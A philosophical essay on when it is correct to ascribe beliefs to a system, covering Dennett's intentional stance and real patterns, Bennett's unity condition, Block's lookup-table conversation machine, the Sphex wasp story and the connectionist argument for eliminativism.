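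A belief in doom, where no action can bring success, is uninformative because it fits all behaviour equally well. Some interpretations are more specific and make a system's own policy the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues show that every deterministic system, meaning one whose history settles its next action, has such an interpretation, so having one doesn't distinguish real agents from other systems. They imagine an environment that gives a 3/4 chance of success at each step for as long as the system does exactly what it actually does. After the first step at which it does anything else, success becomes impossible. The system's own policy is bound to succeed in the long run, because its chance of having had no success after *n* steps is (1/4)ⁿ. A policy that departs from it at the first step can succeed only on that step, so its chance is 3/4.

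A system that behaves randomly has no such interpretation. If it tosses a coin to choose between two policies, its chance of success is the average of theirs, so one of the two must do at least as well. A set of beliefs and aims can therefore uniquely specify a system, in the sense of leaving only one rational policy, exactly when the system is deterministic. Other sets of beliefs and aims may fit the same system.

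A stone is an even worse case. If a stone can only stay put, it has only one possible policy. That policy is the only optimal one in every conceivable environment, so an interpreter may ascribe any beliefs and any aims to the stone.

McGregor and colleagues conclude that behaviour that is optimal for some goal has no distinctive feature by which anyone could recognise an agent. They also say that their framework gives no way to rank one permissible ascription above another. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had already proved a related result about separating an agent's wants from its biases.

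McGregor and colleagues suspect that the limits of real agents could make a belief ascription objectively correct. Their example is a driver on a motorway who wants to turn off at the second exit but can't remember whether they have passed any exits. Always turning gets the driver off at the first exit, and never turning keeps them on the motorway for ever. The only optimal policy for a driver without memory is to toss a coin at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. An interpreter who takes the driver's memory into account can therefore make sense of the coin-tossing, which no set of beliefs and aims would uniquely specify for an agent without limits. But this doesn't yet make any interpretation the correct one.

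### Beliefs that change with the evidence

An interpreter who can see inside the system can apply stricter conditions. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, require the interpreter to assign each internal state a belief, expressed as probabilities. When a sensor reading moves the system from one state to another, the new belief must follow from the old belief and the reading by Bayes's theorem. The system's actions must also be the best ones according to those beliefs. The beliefs may be false, as long as they change consistently.

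This rules out many ascriptions, but a consistent one is still easy to find. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved that an observer can ascribe beliefs to anything that keeps some condition within bounds, using a simpler kind of belief that only separates what is possible from what isn't. They start with a set of acceptable pairs, each made up of a state of the system and a state of its surroundings. Once the system and its surroundings are in this set, they never leave it. The observer says that a system in a given state believes its surroundings are in one of the states paired with that state. After the system acts and receives a reading, the new pair is also in the set, so the new belief follows from the old belief and the reading.

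Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees Celsius, and the room is never above 23 while the boiler is on or below 21 while it is off. The observer can then say that when the thermostat has the boiler on, it believes the room is between 19 and 23 degrees, and when it has the boiler off, it believes the room is between 21 and 25.

The theorem applies to a doorstop as well. A doorstop has only one state, so it has only one belief, roughly that everything is as it should be, and nothing ever changes it. Virgo and colleagues call this a trivial interpretation. They contrast it with a detective who searches for clues, questions witnesses and eliminates suspects. The beliefs an observer ascribes to the detective change in complicated ways with what the detective finds, and they affect what the detective looks for next.

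One mark of a serious interpretation is therefore that the ascribed beliefs depend on evidence. The beliefs ascribed to the doorstop and the stone don't depend on it at all, while those ascribed to the thermostat depend on it a little, since the thermostat switches between two of them. This difference of degree doesn't settle whether two beliefs are enough, or whether the thermostat has any.

### What the Martians would miss

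Dennett dismissed the lectern because its supposed beliefs predicted nothing. Everyone already knew it would stay put, and he had chosen the belief and the desire to fit. The example of the bomb on the ladder has the same fault, because nobody could have said what the man believed the bomb required until he had done it. But ascribing beliefs and desires to people, animals and chess computers regularly predicts what they do, and often there is no other practical way to predict it.

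Nozick's Martians are a problem for this answer because they do have another way. They can work out days in advance which ink marks will appear on the tape that reports Wall Street's closing share prices, without attributing beliefs to anyone.

Dennett replied with the example of a stockbroker who orders 500 shares in General Motors. The Martians predict the exact movements of his finger on the dial and vibrations of his vocal cords. But the effect on the market would have been the same if he had dialled with another finger or used other words, or if another broker had placed the order. Martians who never noticed this would not understand what they had predicted. Dennett compared them to someone who studies an engine without realising that spark plugs of many designs would do the same job.

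In a second example, a Martian and a human hold a prediction contest. They watch Mrs Gardner answer her telephone. She asks whether the caller is coming home early with the boss, and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop on the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after many calculations, including how the car will avoid a collision by slowing down at a junction five miles away. To someone who knew nothing of beliefs and desires, the human's success would look like magic. Dennett noticed a flaw in the story. The Martian must already think of the human as a believer in order to compete with them.

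The spark plug example shows only that the Martians need some category that ignores physical details, which is less than Dennett wanted. "Device that ignites the fuel" is such a category, and it involves no beliefs. The stronger part of his reply is that people's actions often depend on what they believe or want, and on none of the countless other ways in which they might differ. The caller would have bought the wine on any route home, but not if he had believed there was plenty in the cellar.

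Dennett concluded that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that how well it works is an objective fact. Anyone can also try to predict people's lives from their dates of birth, but that strategy doesn't work.

### Measuring a pattern in bits

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, tried to say more exactly when a pattern is real. He printed six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. Each row originally alternated ten black dots with ten white, so that the rows together formed five black bars. His program then added random noise to each picture, at levels ranging from 1% to 50%.

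One way to send such a picture is to list the colour of every dot. This takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and it works for any picture. Another way is to send the rule and then the exceptions. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone can find it. He took the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a random series as one that has no such description.

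The saving is easy to calculate. If a share *e* of the cells is wrong, and the errors are scattered at random, the total cost is about

cost of stating the rule + 900 × H(*e*) bits,

where H(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*). H is the entropy of one cell, which is the average number of bits it takes to say whether the cell is right or wrong.

| Share of cells wrong | Wrong cells | Bits for the exceptions | Bits saved, before paying for the rule |
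|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 90 | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 225 | 730 | 170 |
| 33% | 297 | 823 | 77 |
| 50% | 450 | 900 | 0 |

These figures assume an efficient code. Listing the position of each wrong cell takes nearly ten bits, so with ninety wrong cells a simple list would save almost nothing, while a good code saves more than half the bits. When 50% of the cells are wrong, no code helps, because the rule is no better than a guess and stating it makes the message slightly longer.

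But if 90% of the cells were wrong, listing the exceptions would take as many bits as at 10%, because the picture would show the same bars with the colours swapped. Errors destroy a pattern only if they are unpredictable.

Suppose each cell stands for an occasion on which a person either does or doesn't do what their beliefs and desires make rational. Someone who acts irrationally on a quarter of these occasions still shows a pattern, though a much weaker one than someone who does so once in a hundred. Most real choices also offer more than two options, which makes an imperfect interpretation more valuable. It takes five bits to specify which of 32 legal moves a chess player made. If an interpreter predicts the right move half the time, it takes one bit to record whether the prediction was right and, when it was wrong, about five more to specify the actual move. That is about 3.5 bits on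 average, so even this poor record saves about 1.5 bits a move.

Trivial interpretations fail this test. An interpreter who says the man believes a bomb will go off unless he moves in precisely such a way has to list every movement, so the ascription is at least as long as the behaviour. Dennett answered a similar trick, in which the sender gives each picture a short name, such as "F", and sends only the name. A system with a name for every possible 900-bit picture would need names 900 bits long. The belief that everything is hopeless is short, but it excludes nothing, so the interpreter still has to list everything the system does. The stone's behaviour already has a very short description, and ascribing beliefs about the centre of civilisation can only make it longer.

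The thermostat is harder to dismiss because a year's record of its switching has a clear pattern, which "it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes what its sensor tells it" describes briefly. But "it turns the boiler on below 20 degrees and off above" also describes the pattern briefly. Being able to compress the record shows that the thermostat's behaviour has a pattern, but not that the pattern has anything to do with belief.

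### When beliefs group what mechanisms do not

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) proposed a "unity condition" that deals with this case. He argued that explaining an animal's behaviour by its thoughts and wants is justified only when this brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. The condition was his answer to why anyone should give such explanations when chemical ones go deeper and are more precise. Another possible answer is that chemistry cannot explain some movements, but Bennett thought nobody believed this any more. He found two further answers in Dennett, that we often don't know the chemistry and that the choice of explanation needs no justification, and thought Dennett needed a better one.

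He illustrated it with a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. Since one kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, a single sentence linking the two covers every case, and attributing a belief about food to the creature would explain nothing more.

Another animal gets food in many ways. It may dig when it smells one thing, climb when it sees another and chase when it hears a third. No single stimulus or movement is common to all these episodes, but in each one the animal could do something that would bring it food, and it makes a movement that tends to do so. Bennett held that if the episodes can't be grouped without mentioning getting food, an interpreter may say that the animal does these things because it thinks they will get it food. The interpreter can then also predict that the animal will go after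 a particular rabbit somehow, which couldn't be predicted from a list of reflexes.

Because animals make mistakes, Bennett required only that the situation resemble, to an animal with those senses, one in which the same movement would have brought food. A mouse that runs to plastic cheese still belongs to the group.

Bennett used the same method to decide *which* belief to ascribe. When a monkey gives a warning cry and its companions climb trees, it may want them to climb trees, or it may want them to think that a leopard is nearby. If monkeys use information about leopards in several ways, and the monkey cries out whenever its companions could use it in any of these ways, then only the second interpretation covers all the cases. A trivial interpretation could never pass this test, because it is built from the particular movements and would have to change with each of them.

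The thermostat fails the unity condition, since a low temperature closes the switch every time. Some thermostats use a metal strip that bends and others use a chip, but we don't need thoughts and wants to group these designs together, because "closes the switch when it is cold" already describes them all.

Dennett saw no magic moment at which a thermostat, as it is gradually improved, starts to have beliefs. A simple thermostat has no idea of heat or boilers, he observed, so one could say at most that it believes that something is too much this way or that. Connected to other equipment, the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagined giving it an eye that can pick out people shivering, an ear so that somebody can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in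 December. It also chooses its fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. With each addition, it becomes harder to think of anything but the temperature of a room that the device could be controlling, and more reasonable to say that its states are about heat and about that room.

The improved thermostat satisfies Bennett's condition too. Shivering, a spoken complaint and the word "Winnipeg" have no physical property in common that would explain why each leads it to order fuel, burn fuel or seal a window. They are all evidence that the room is cold or soon will be. Bennett agreed that unity comes in degrees, but insisted that some things, including the ordinary thermostat, are not on the scale at all. The disagreement over whether the ordinary thermostat has no beliefs or only the faintest trace of them seems small, because the two philosophers agree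 about what would have to change to make the ascription worth taking seriously.

Each test also repairs a weakness in the other. Someone could get round the unity condition by joining hundreds of separate reflexes with "or" and calling the result a single mechanistic generalisation. Compression gives a reason to reject this, because the list of reflexes grows with every new way the animal finds of getting food, while "it does what it thinks will get it food" stays the same length. Bennett adds a comparison that compression lacks, since he requires a description in terms of beliefs to do better than the best description without them, and not just better than the full list of what happened.

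### Whether the observer decides what is real

The obvious objection is that patterns depend on who is looking, and Dennett supplied much of the evidence for this. People see only gibberish when one of his noisier pictures is converted into a string of letters and digits, although the data are the same. Expert chess players can accurately reproduce a position from a real game after looking at it, but they do much worse when the pieces are placed at random, and novices find both equally hard. Creatures with other senses or interests might notice patterns that no human would.

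Dennett answered that such patterns exist even if nobody notices them, since a shorter description can exist without anyone having thought of it. This is a good answer to the charge that whether a system has beliefs depends on who is observing it, but observers still choose what to describe and which language to describe it in.

The Game of Life, which Dennett also discussed, makes the choice of data clear. The mathematician John Conway invented this world of square cells, each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three will be on, and every other cell will be off. That rule is the world's whole physics, and nothing in it is hidden. Yet in principle someone could arrange the cells into a computer that plays chess. A self-reproducing machine that included such a computer would need about 10¹³ cells. An observer who knew what the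 machine was doing could predict its next move by working out which move was best, while anyone else would have to calculate trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

If the data are the states of all the cells, however, beliefs do badly. The law and the starting arrangement yield every later state without exception, which no description of a chess player could do. Beliefs give the better account only if the data are the *moves*, because an account of the moves in terms of cells would first have to specify 10¹³ of them. The stockbroker's beliefs likewise give a better account than physics of what he buys, though not of where his particles go. People's interests determine whether his purchases are the data to be explained, but not which account of them is shorter.

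A subtler problem is that the length of a description depends on the language, since any picture has a short description in a language with a short word for it. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, accept the usual reply from information theory, that this effect is negligible if the basic language is simple enough. But people who interpret one another do not start from a simple language. For example, "She will make the best move" is a short prediction only for someone who can already work out what the best move is.

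Conditional complexity, a measure that Suñé and Martínez use for another purpose, is the length of the shortest program that can produce the data when the program can consult other information. A recording of a conversation, for example, takes fewer bits if the program can consult statistics about human speech. Similarly, we can ask how briefly an interpreter who already has a working sense of what is reasonable could describe somebody's behaviour. The answer may be different for an interpreter with a very different sense of what is reasonable, so the pattern is relative to a standard of rationality. But how well any given standard works is still a matter of fact, and a Martian could discover that human behaviour is much simpler to describe using human standards of rationality.

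*Really Real Patterns* (2022) takes another route to a firmer realism. It argues that whether a physical system really has a pattern depends on how hard it is to read the pattern faithfully into the system, and that a short program is enough if the pattern is really there. A fairly short set of instructions could tell an observer which arrangements of cells in the Game of Life stand for which chess moves, but instructions for finding a chess game in the jostling molecules of a stone would have to contain the whole game.

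### Two interpretations of one person

Even after an observer has settled on the data and the standard, two interpretations may do equally well. Dennett imagined that Jones and Brown each have a complete account of what Ella believes and wants. The accounts broadly agree but differ in some details, and Jones and Brown bet on what she will do. When their predictions differ, sometimes Jones wins and sometimes Brown does. Both get rich, and each treats the losses as noise.

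Their disagreements can be serious. Brown may predict that Ella will kill herself when Jones does not. Dennett denied that her suicide would show that Brown had understood her and Jones hadn't, because Jones can point to other occasions on which Brown was wrong, such as when Ella ordered steak instead of lobster. If their successes and failures show no pattern that either could use to improve, then on his view no deeper fact makes one account a description of her real beliefs and the other a mistake.

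Davidson thought such cases were harmless, like giving a temperature in Fahrenheit and in Celsius. Dennett thought the analogy was flawed because readings on the two scales never conflict, whereas Jones and Brown sometimes place different bets.

The same arithmetic shows how much two equally good accounts could disagree. Suppose Jones and Brown each make 900 yes-or-no predictions and each get 90 wrong, but never the same ones. Listing the exceptions to either account then takes about 422 bits, so neither is better than the other, yet they disagree on 180 occasions. Jones and Brown are right whenever they agree, so a third person who knows both accounts needs only one bit for each disagreement to record which of them was right. This takes 180 bits instead of 422, plus the bits needed to state a second account.

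So each account contains information about Ella that the other lacks. Suñé and Martínez add a requirement to Dennett's. They count a pattern as real only if leaving it out would lose information about the data, so that one pattern described in several ways doesn't count several times. Neither Jones's account nor Brown's is redundant given only the other, which supports Dennett's claim that both patterns are real. It doesn't follow that Ella has both sets of beliefs. The combined description predicts her better than either account alone, but it doesn't describe anyone's point of view, and an interpretivist who wants a single answer about what she believes won't find it there.

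Ties of this kind don't make every interpretation acceptable. Someone who insists that Ella did not believe the gun was loaded may have to add that she thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil, and then explain why she thought so. Each addition makes the account longer without improving its predictions. An ascription can be objectively wrong even where none is uniquely right. The bomb on the ladder, the miserable inspector and the lectern's pride in its location are objectively wrong because other accounts are clearly better.

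A representational realist will object that all this concerns only behaviour, not what produces it. Fodor thought that if people's behaviour fits a pattern of belief, a cleaner version of the pattern must exist in their brains, partly hidden by noise, just as a perfect rule lay behind Dennett's spoiled pictures. In reply, Dennett scattered dots loosely around the places where the bars should be, then had a program repeatedly pick three dots in a column and give them all the majority colour. Fairly sharp bars appeared, though the program had no instruction to draw bars with sharp edges. He thought that evolution and learning could likewise produce orderly behaviour from brains that contain nothing resembling a list of beliefs. We would have to study the brain to find out whether they have, because a pattern in behaviour can't show it.

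## Which internal mechanisms would count against belief

Two systems can produce the same pattern of behaviour in quite different ways. Anything with beliefs presumably has some internal mechanism, so finding one doesn't by itself count against ascribing beliefs. But some mechanisms seem to be of the wrong kind, and someone who finds one of these behind a system's sensible behaviour may want to stop ascribing beliefs to it.

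### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour, whatever the other person types. Its programmers list every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one speaker's remarks are all sensible. When somebody types an opening sentence, the machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the person replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on until the hour is up.

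Block thought this machine had "the intelligence of a toaster". By intelligence he meant the possession of thought or reason, so his verdict applies to belief too. If the machine makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun for exactly that conversation. Block compared the machine to a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. People who learn Jones's method stop thinking he is a genius, though his moves are just as good.

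Block objected to the machine because its processing is elementary, not because it works differently from a human being. He imagined Martians who trade with us and write for our journals but process information in a very different way, and he thought it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. The machine's history is not the problem either. If the same list had come into existence by a cosmic accident, the machine would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary.

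Suppose a woman types that her sister lives in Leeds. The machine's later replies will fit this fact, so if she asks which of her relatives lives in Yorkshire, it will mention her sister. If she had worded the fact differently or typed it ten minutes later, the machine would have replied just as well, but it would have taken its replies from different conversations on the list. It has no state that is common to all these cases and combines with a record of where Leeds is. It keeps her sentence but uses it only to find matching conversations, as it would use a line of gibberish. A representational realist can therefore say that the machine doesn't believe that her sister lives in Leeds, or anything else.

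Interpretivists have more difficulty denying that the machine has beliefs. "It thinks her sister lives in Leeds" predicts the machine's replies far more briefly than the list does, so the ascription passes the test of compression. An interpretivist who considers only what a system does and would do has to count the machine as a believer, and some accept this. According to Block, Dennett instead added the condition that an intelligent system must produce its sensible replies without an exponential explosion, in which each further step multiplies the resources the task requires.

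Block answered that accepting this condition means conceding his main point, since it concerns what happens inside the system. He also thought the condition would exclude either too little or too much. A lookup machine might qualify if a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, while human beings might fail to qualify if a system has to avoid it altogether.

Nobody is going to build this machine, because the number of possible conversations is too large. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, strings of twenty words, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of the strings are gibberish, but Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that about 10³⁰ of them are grammatical sentences. Block supposed that 10¹⁵ of these make sense and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible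 conversations. Even Basic English, a simplified version of the language with 850 words, allows about 10⁵⁸ strings of twenty words.

Whether that matters depends on which claim the machine is meant to refute. If someone defines a widow as a woman who wears black, an imaginary widow in a red dress refutes the definition, even if no widow has ever worn red. Similarly, someone who defines thinking as the capacity to converse sensibly must accept what the definition implies about imaginary machines, including those too big for the universe. Block added that any law of nature that rules the machine out is a law of physics, about how much information fits into a given space, not a law of psychology.

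The size of a lookup table matters if the claim is only that sensible conversation is good evidence of thought. No table could cover every conversation, so anything that can talk sensibly about whatever comes up must be doing it some other way. But a system can easily answer a few familiar questions from a stored list, so sensible answers to those don't rule out a table.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* defends behaviourism differently, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour and that the nature of its inner processes is irrelevant. Block had considered one possible failing in the machine's conversation, its inability to discuss this week's news, and replied that an intelligent castaway who had heard nothing for twenty-five years couldn't discuss it either.

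### A body controlled from Mars

In 1983, the British philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a similar machine, a computer on Mars that controls a human body with no brain. The computer contains a vast but finite list, which specifies what a typical human would do given any past history and any present stimulation. The body therefore behaves in all circumstances just as a human would. Peacocke concluded that it has no beliefs or desires and is "just a Martian marionette".

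A body's distance from what controls it can't alone be the reason to deny it beliefs. Suppose surgeons moved Sydney's brain to a laboratory and connected it to her body by radio. She would still walk to the fridge because she wanted a beer and thought there was one in it. Similarly, Byrne thinks that shrinking Peacocke's computer to the size of a brain and putting it inside the body's skull ought not to change anyone's opinion of the body's mental life. The case is then simply a lookup table controlling a body, and the objection to it is the same as the objection to Block's machine.

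Control by somebody else, however, would count against ascribing beliefs to the body. Suppose a Martian operator watches through the body's eyes and works its limbs and voice. The body tells a neighbour that her roses are lovely and stops to smell them each morning, while the operator finds them hideous. The believer here is the operator, who doesn't believe what the body says. Block made a similar remark about a two-way radio with an intelligent person at the other end, which replies sensibly to whatever one says but has no capacity of its own to do so.

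An interpreter who watched only the body in Peacocke's story would ascribe a full set of beliefs to it, including one about the roses. Byrne allows interpretivists to tell their ideal interpreter that the body is a hollow shell controlled from Mars, if that matters. But they can't tell the interpreter that the controllers are thinking beings, because the interpreter is supposed to work out who has beliefs. If the interpreter tried to settle first whether the Martians think, they might turn out to be marionettes of the Venusians, and the Venusians of the Plutonians. Byrne avoids this regress by treating the thinking Martians as inessential to Peacocke's story.

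They are needed in the story about the roses, but an interpreter could begin with facts about causes, which can be stated without mentioning beliefs. If the body collapses when the signal stops, while whatever sends the signal keeps reacting to its surroundings, the interpreter has been studying only part of a larger system. That system includes an operator who grimaces at the screen, and its behaviour as a whole fits a person who dislikes the roses and is pretending otherwise.

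A representational realist would look for states that carry information and guide what the body does, wherever those states are located. Peacocke's computer contains only its list, so on this view nothing in his story believes anything. If the computer were organised like a human brain, the realist might ascribe beliefs to the computer and the body together. Byrne considers even Peacocke's own verdict debatable.

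### The wasp that keeps checking her burrow

The *Sphex* wasp, Dennett's example of rigid behaviour, brings a cricket to her burrow as food for her young. Before pulling it in, she goes inside for what looks like an inspection. As philosophers usually tell the story, she will repeat the visit for ever if an experimenter keeps moving the cricket while she is inside. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent until a test like this reveals its rigidity.

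The repetition casts doubt on whether the wasp has the belief that seemed to explain her visit. If she wanted the cricket in the burrow and had just learned that the burrow was safe, we would expect her to pull the cricket straight in. The philosopher Peter Carruthers concluded that she appears to have no conception of the sequence's overall goal and no beliefs about what each step contributes to it.

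Dennett used the word "killjoy" for low-level explanations that make a more flattering account of an animal unnecessary. The killjoy explanation of the wasp's behaviour is that arriving at the entrance with a cricket triggers a visit to the burrow, regardless of what happened a minute earlier. Morgan's canon, a well-known rule in animal psychology, favours such explanations. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894 that researchers should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough.

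It is hard to say when the lower explanation is enough. By Bennett's unity condition, it is enough if one kind of stimulus and one kind of movement cover every case. Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, explains how to test this on an animal that seems to avoid leopards but may only be responding to a certain smell with a fixed movement, whether inborn or learned. Researchers have to give the animal signs of a leopard without the smell, and put it in places where its usual movement wouldn't take it to safety. If it still gets away, either at once or after some practice, the smell doesn't explain everything it does, and the researchers have some reason to mention leopards when they explain its behavior.

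In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the wasp anecdote to its origin and found that the observations were mixed from the start. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who first reported the behaviour in 1879, moved one wasp's cricket forty times, but in another colony of the same species the wasps dragged their crickets straight in after a few trials. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham studied a related wasp that stopped making the extra visits after fewer than ten removals on each of three days. Morgan himself reported their result in 1900.

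A popular 1931 book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells reported both Fabre's forty trials and the Peckhams' contrary result. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer, listed the book among his references in 1963 but left out the Peckhams' result. Keijzer found that philosophers and cognitive scientists repeated Wooldridge's version for decades.

In 1985 Jane Brockmann published the most systematic test that Keijzer describes. She tried to move the prey of 31 wasps fifteen times each. Twelve wasps went back into the burrow every time, ten stopped repeating the visit and pulled the prey in, five gave up searching for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought even the repetition was useful, because prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in from the wrong position. Some related wasps also use the visit to turn round.

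These results refute the claim that every *Sphex* repeats her routine forever, but they do not establish that the wasps have beliefs. The trigger may simply weaken with repetition, and do so faster in some wasps than in others. Better evidence comes from a digger wasp species that looks after several nests at once, which the Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends and his future wife studied in the 1930s and early 1940s. They replaced natural nests with plaster ones to change the contents. They found that when a wasp visited a nest without bringing food, she adjusted what she brought later according to the size of the larva and the number of caterpillars left. A single visit could still affect her behavior the next day. Yet wasps of the same species repeated their routine up to twenty times when Baerends moved a caterpillar away from the entrance.

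The same animal can be rigid in one routine and use information flexibly in another. An interpretivist could reasonably ascribe to the wasp something like a belief that a certain larva needs more food, since this predicts what she will bring, but not a belief about whether the burrow is clear. A representational realist would note that her visit to a nest must leave a lasting trace in her that stores the nest's condition and guides what she does there. Whether the trace is a belief would depend on how much else she can use it for. The loop at the entrance does not show, on either view, that the wasp has no beliefs.

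### Beliefs stored on top of one another

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, described a mechanism that would threaten all human beliefs at once. They began with the ordinary assumption that a person can lose one belief and keep the rest. Henry, for example, can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. People also assume that a belief can influence someone's reasoning on one occasion and not on another. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. Most people would say there is a fact about whether Clouseau relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train,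 or both.

Ramsey and colleagues named this conception "propositional modularity". It holds that beliefs are functionally separate states that have content and cause other beliefs and actions. They then trained a small artificial neural network to classify sixteen sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", as true or false. The network had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit, whose value was close to 1 for "true" and close to 0 for "false". After training, it also classified two new sentences correctly, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales".

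No single part of the network stored the information that dogs have fur. Each connection helped to store many sentences, and each answer drew on many connections, so the information was superposed. Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs", and many of its connections differed from the first network's. Both networks had learned that dogs have fur, but nothing in a description of their units and connections identified what they had in common.

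The argument concludes that if human memory works like this, and if the network is a rival to psychological theories of memory rather than an account of the hardware beneath them, then there are no beliefs. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* calls this the most widely debated argument for eliminativism based on such networks.

Some critics looked for separate states that Ramsey and colleagues might have missed. When the network processes "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units show a distinctive pattern of activity, and perhaps this pattern is the belief. But the pattern disappears as soon as the network processes something else, whereas people can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. A disposition to produce the pattern would last long enough. Ramsey and colleagues objected that one such disposition can't be active while another is idle, because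 the same connections underlie them all. They conceded that the discovery of a hidden code that kept the sentences separate would seriously undermine their argument. Researchers now search for comparable internal states in language models.

The British philosopher Andy Clark argued that beliefs can be causes without being separate states. Someone who telephones for help after seeing a car crash would not have called if she hadn't believed there had been a crash, but she would have called even if she hadn't believed that cats have fur. Clark thought this was enough to say which belief caused the call.

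In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich replied to Clark's test with an example about Inspector Clouseau. Clouseau relies on his belief about the train, but if he had lacked it, he would have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test therefore gives the wrong answer, because the belief about the train did lead him to the conclusion.

Any cause with a backup creates this difficulty, but a more specific question may avoid it. Told mid-reasoning that the train was running after all, Clouseau would have hesitated if he was relying on his belief about the train, but carried on if he was relying on his belief about the hotel. A brain that stored its beliefs in superposed form could still differ in this way from one occasion to another because it reasons in stages, whereas the small network gets from the sentence to the answer in a single pass and so could not.

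Even if ordinary people are wrong to think of beliefs as separate, beliefs may still exist. Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, but the planets existed. Ramsey and colleagues accepted this but argued that beliefs would be more like caloric, the nonexistent fluid that scientists once thought heat was made of. Stich later came to doubt that there is generally a definite answer to how wrong a theory must be before the things it describes don't exist. If there is no such answer, finding that human memory is superposed could show that people misunderstand belief, but not that nobody believes anything.

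Interpretivists can reject the argument's first step, because they don't have to assume that beliefs are separate inner states. Stich grants that, on the view Dennett often seems to hold, no discovery about a creature's mechanism could show that it lacks beliefs, provided it behaves appropriately. That view fits awkwardly with the condition Dennett accepted in response to Block's machine. An interpretivist can still deny that the small network believes that dogs have fur, since it uses this information only to classify a few sentences.

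Representational realists are divided over the conditional. Those who agree with Fodor that beliefs are sentences in an inner language can accept it and conclude that human memory doesn't work like the network, which is why Ramsey and colleagues expected Fodor to welcome their argument. Realists who require only that some internal state carries the content and guides behaviour can allow the same connections to hold many beliefs at once.

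### What makes a mechanism the wrong kind

A belief normally responds to many sorts of evidence and serves whatever aims its owner has. If Sydney believes that there is beer in the fridge, she may fetch one, tell a guest or cross beer off her shopping list, and she will stop believing it if she finds the shelf empty. A mechanism counts against a belief when it prevents this flexibility. The wasp at the entrance is inflexible because what she learned on her last visit makes no difference to what she does next. The remote-controlled body is controlled by the operator's beliefs, which are not the body's own. Block's machine has a separate reply for each occasion and no state that plays the role of a belief.

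The objection from superposed storage is the weakest of the four, because stored information can affect what a system does even if it has no separate location. The small network could judge a new sentence about cats only because of what it had learned from other sentences.

Interpretivists and representational realists disagree most sharply about Block's machine, which nobody could build. A real system can't store a reply for every situation, so one that copes with a wide range of new situations must store information and reuse it in different combinations. So in practice, the behaviour that leads an interpretivist to ascribe a belief is also evidence of the kind of state a realist requires. To check whether a system has such a state, researchers can change what it has learned and see which of its later actions change, as the Baerendses did with their plaster nests.

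## Why interpreters assume rationality, and what happens as the assumption weakens

Knowing that Sydney believes there is beer in the fridge helps an observer predict what she will do only if she uses the belief sensibly. Many philosophers go further and accept the rationality constraint, the claim that the meaning of "belief" requires anything with beliefs to be at least minimally rational. Smithies, Lennon and Samuels, in *Delusions and Madmen*, accept that anyone with beliefs *ought* to hold them rationally, but they distinguish this from the rationality constraint. A gambler who thinks that a run of losses makes a win more likely breaks a norm of reasoning, but he still has beliefs. According to the rationality constraint, he would have none if he broke enough of these norms.

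Dennett, Davidson and the American philosopher David Lewis all defended the constraint, but for different reasons.

### Dennett's argument from prediction

A mouse with a cat on its left and cheese on its right will avoid the cat only if it puts its beliefs together. It has to infer "I had better not go left" from "there is a cat to the left" and "if there is a cat to the left, I had better not go left". This is modus ponens, the inference from "p" and "if p then q" to "q". In 1971 Dennett concluded from this example that ascribing beliefs to something achieves nothing unless one also supposes that it believes what follows from them. Otherwise nobody could rule out its doing something "utterly stupid".

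The mouse doesn't have to think about logic. An interpreter can ascribe to it many logical beliefs and few rules of inference, or the reverse, and make the same predictions. For example, the belief about what to do if there is a cat could be replaced by a rule that takes the mouse straight from "cat to the left" to "don't go left". But beliefs can't replace all the rules, as Lewis Carroll showed in 1895. If a reasoner needed a further belief before applying modus ponens, it would need another belief before applying that one, and so on without end, so at some point it has to draw the conclusion without one.

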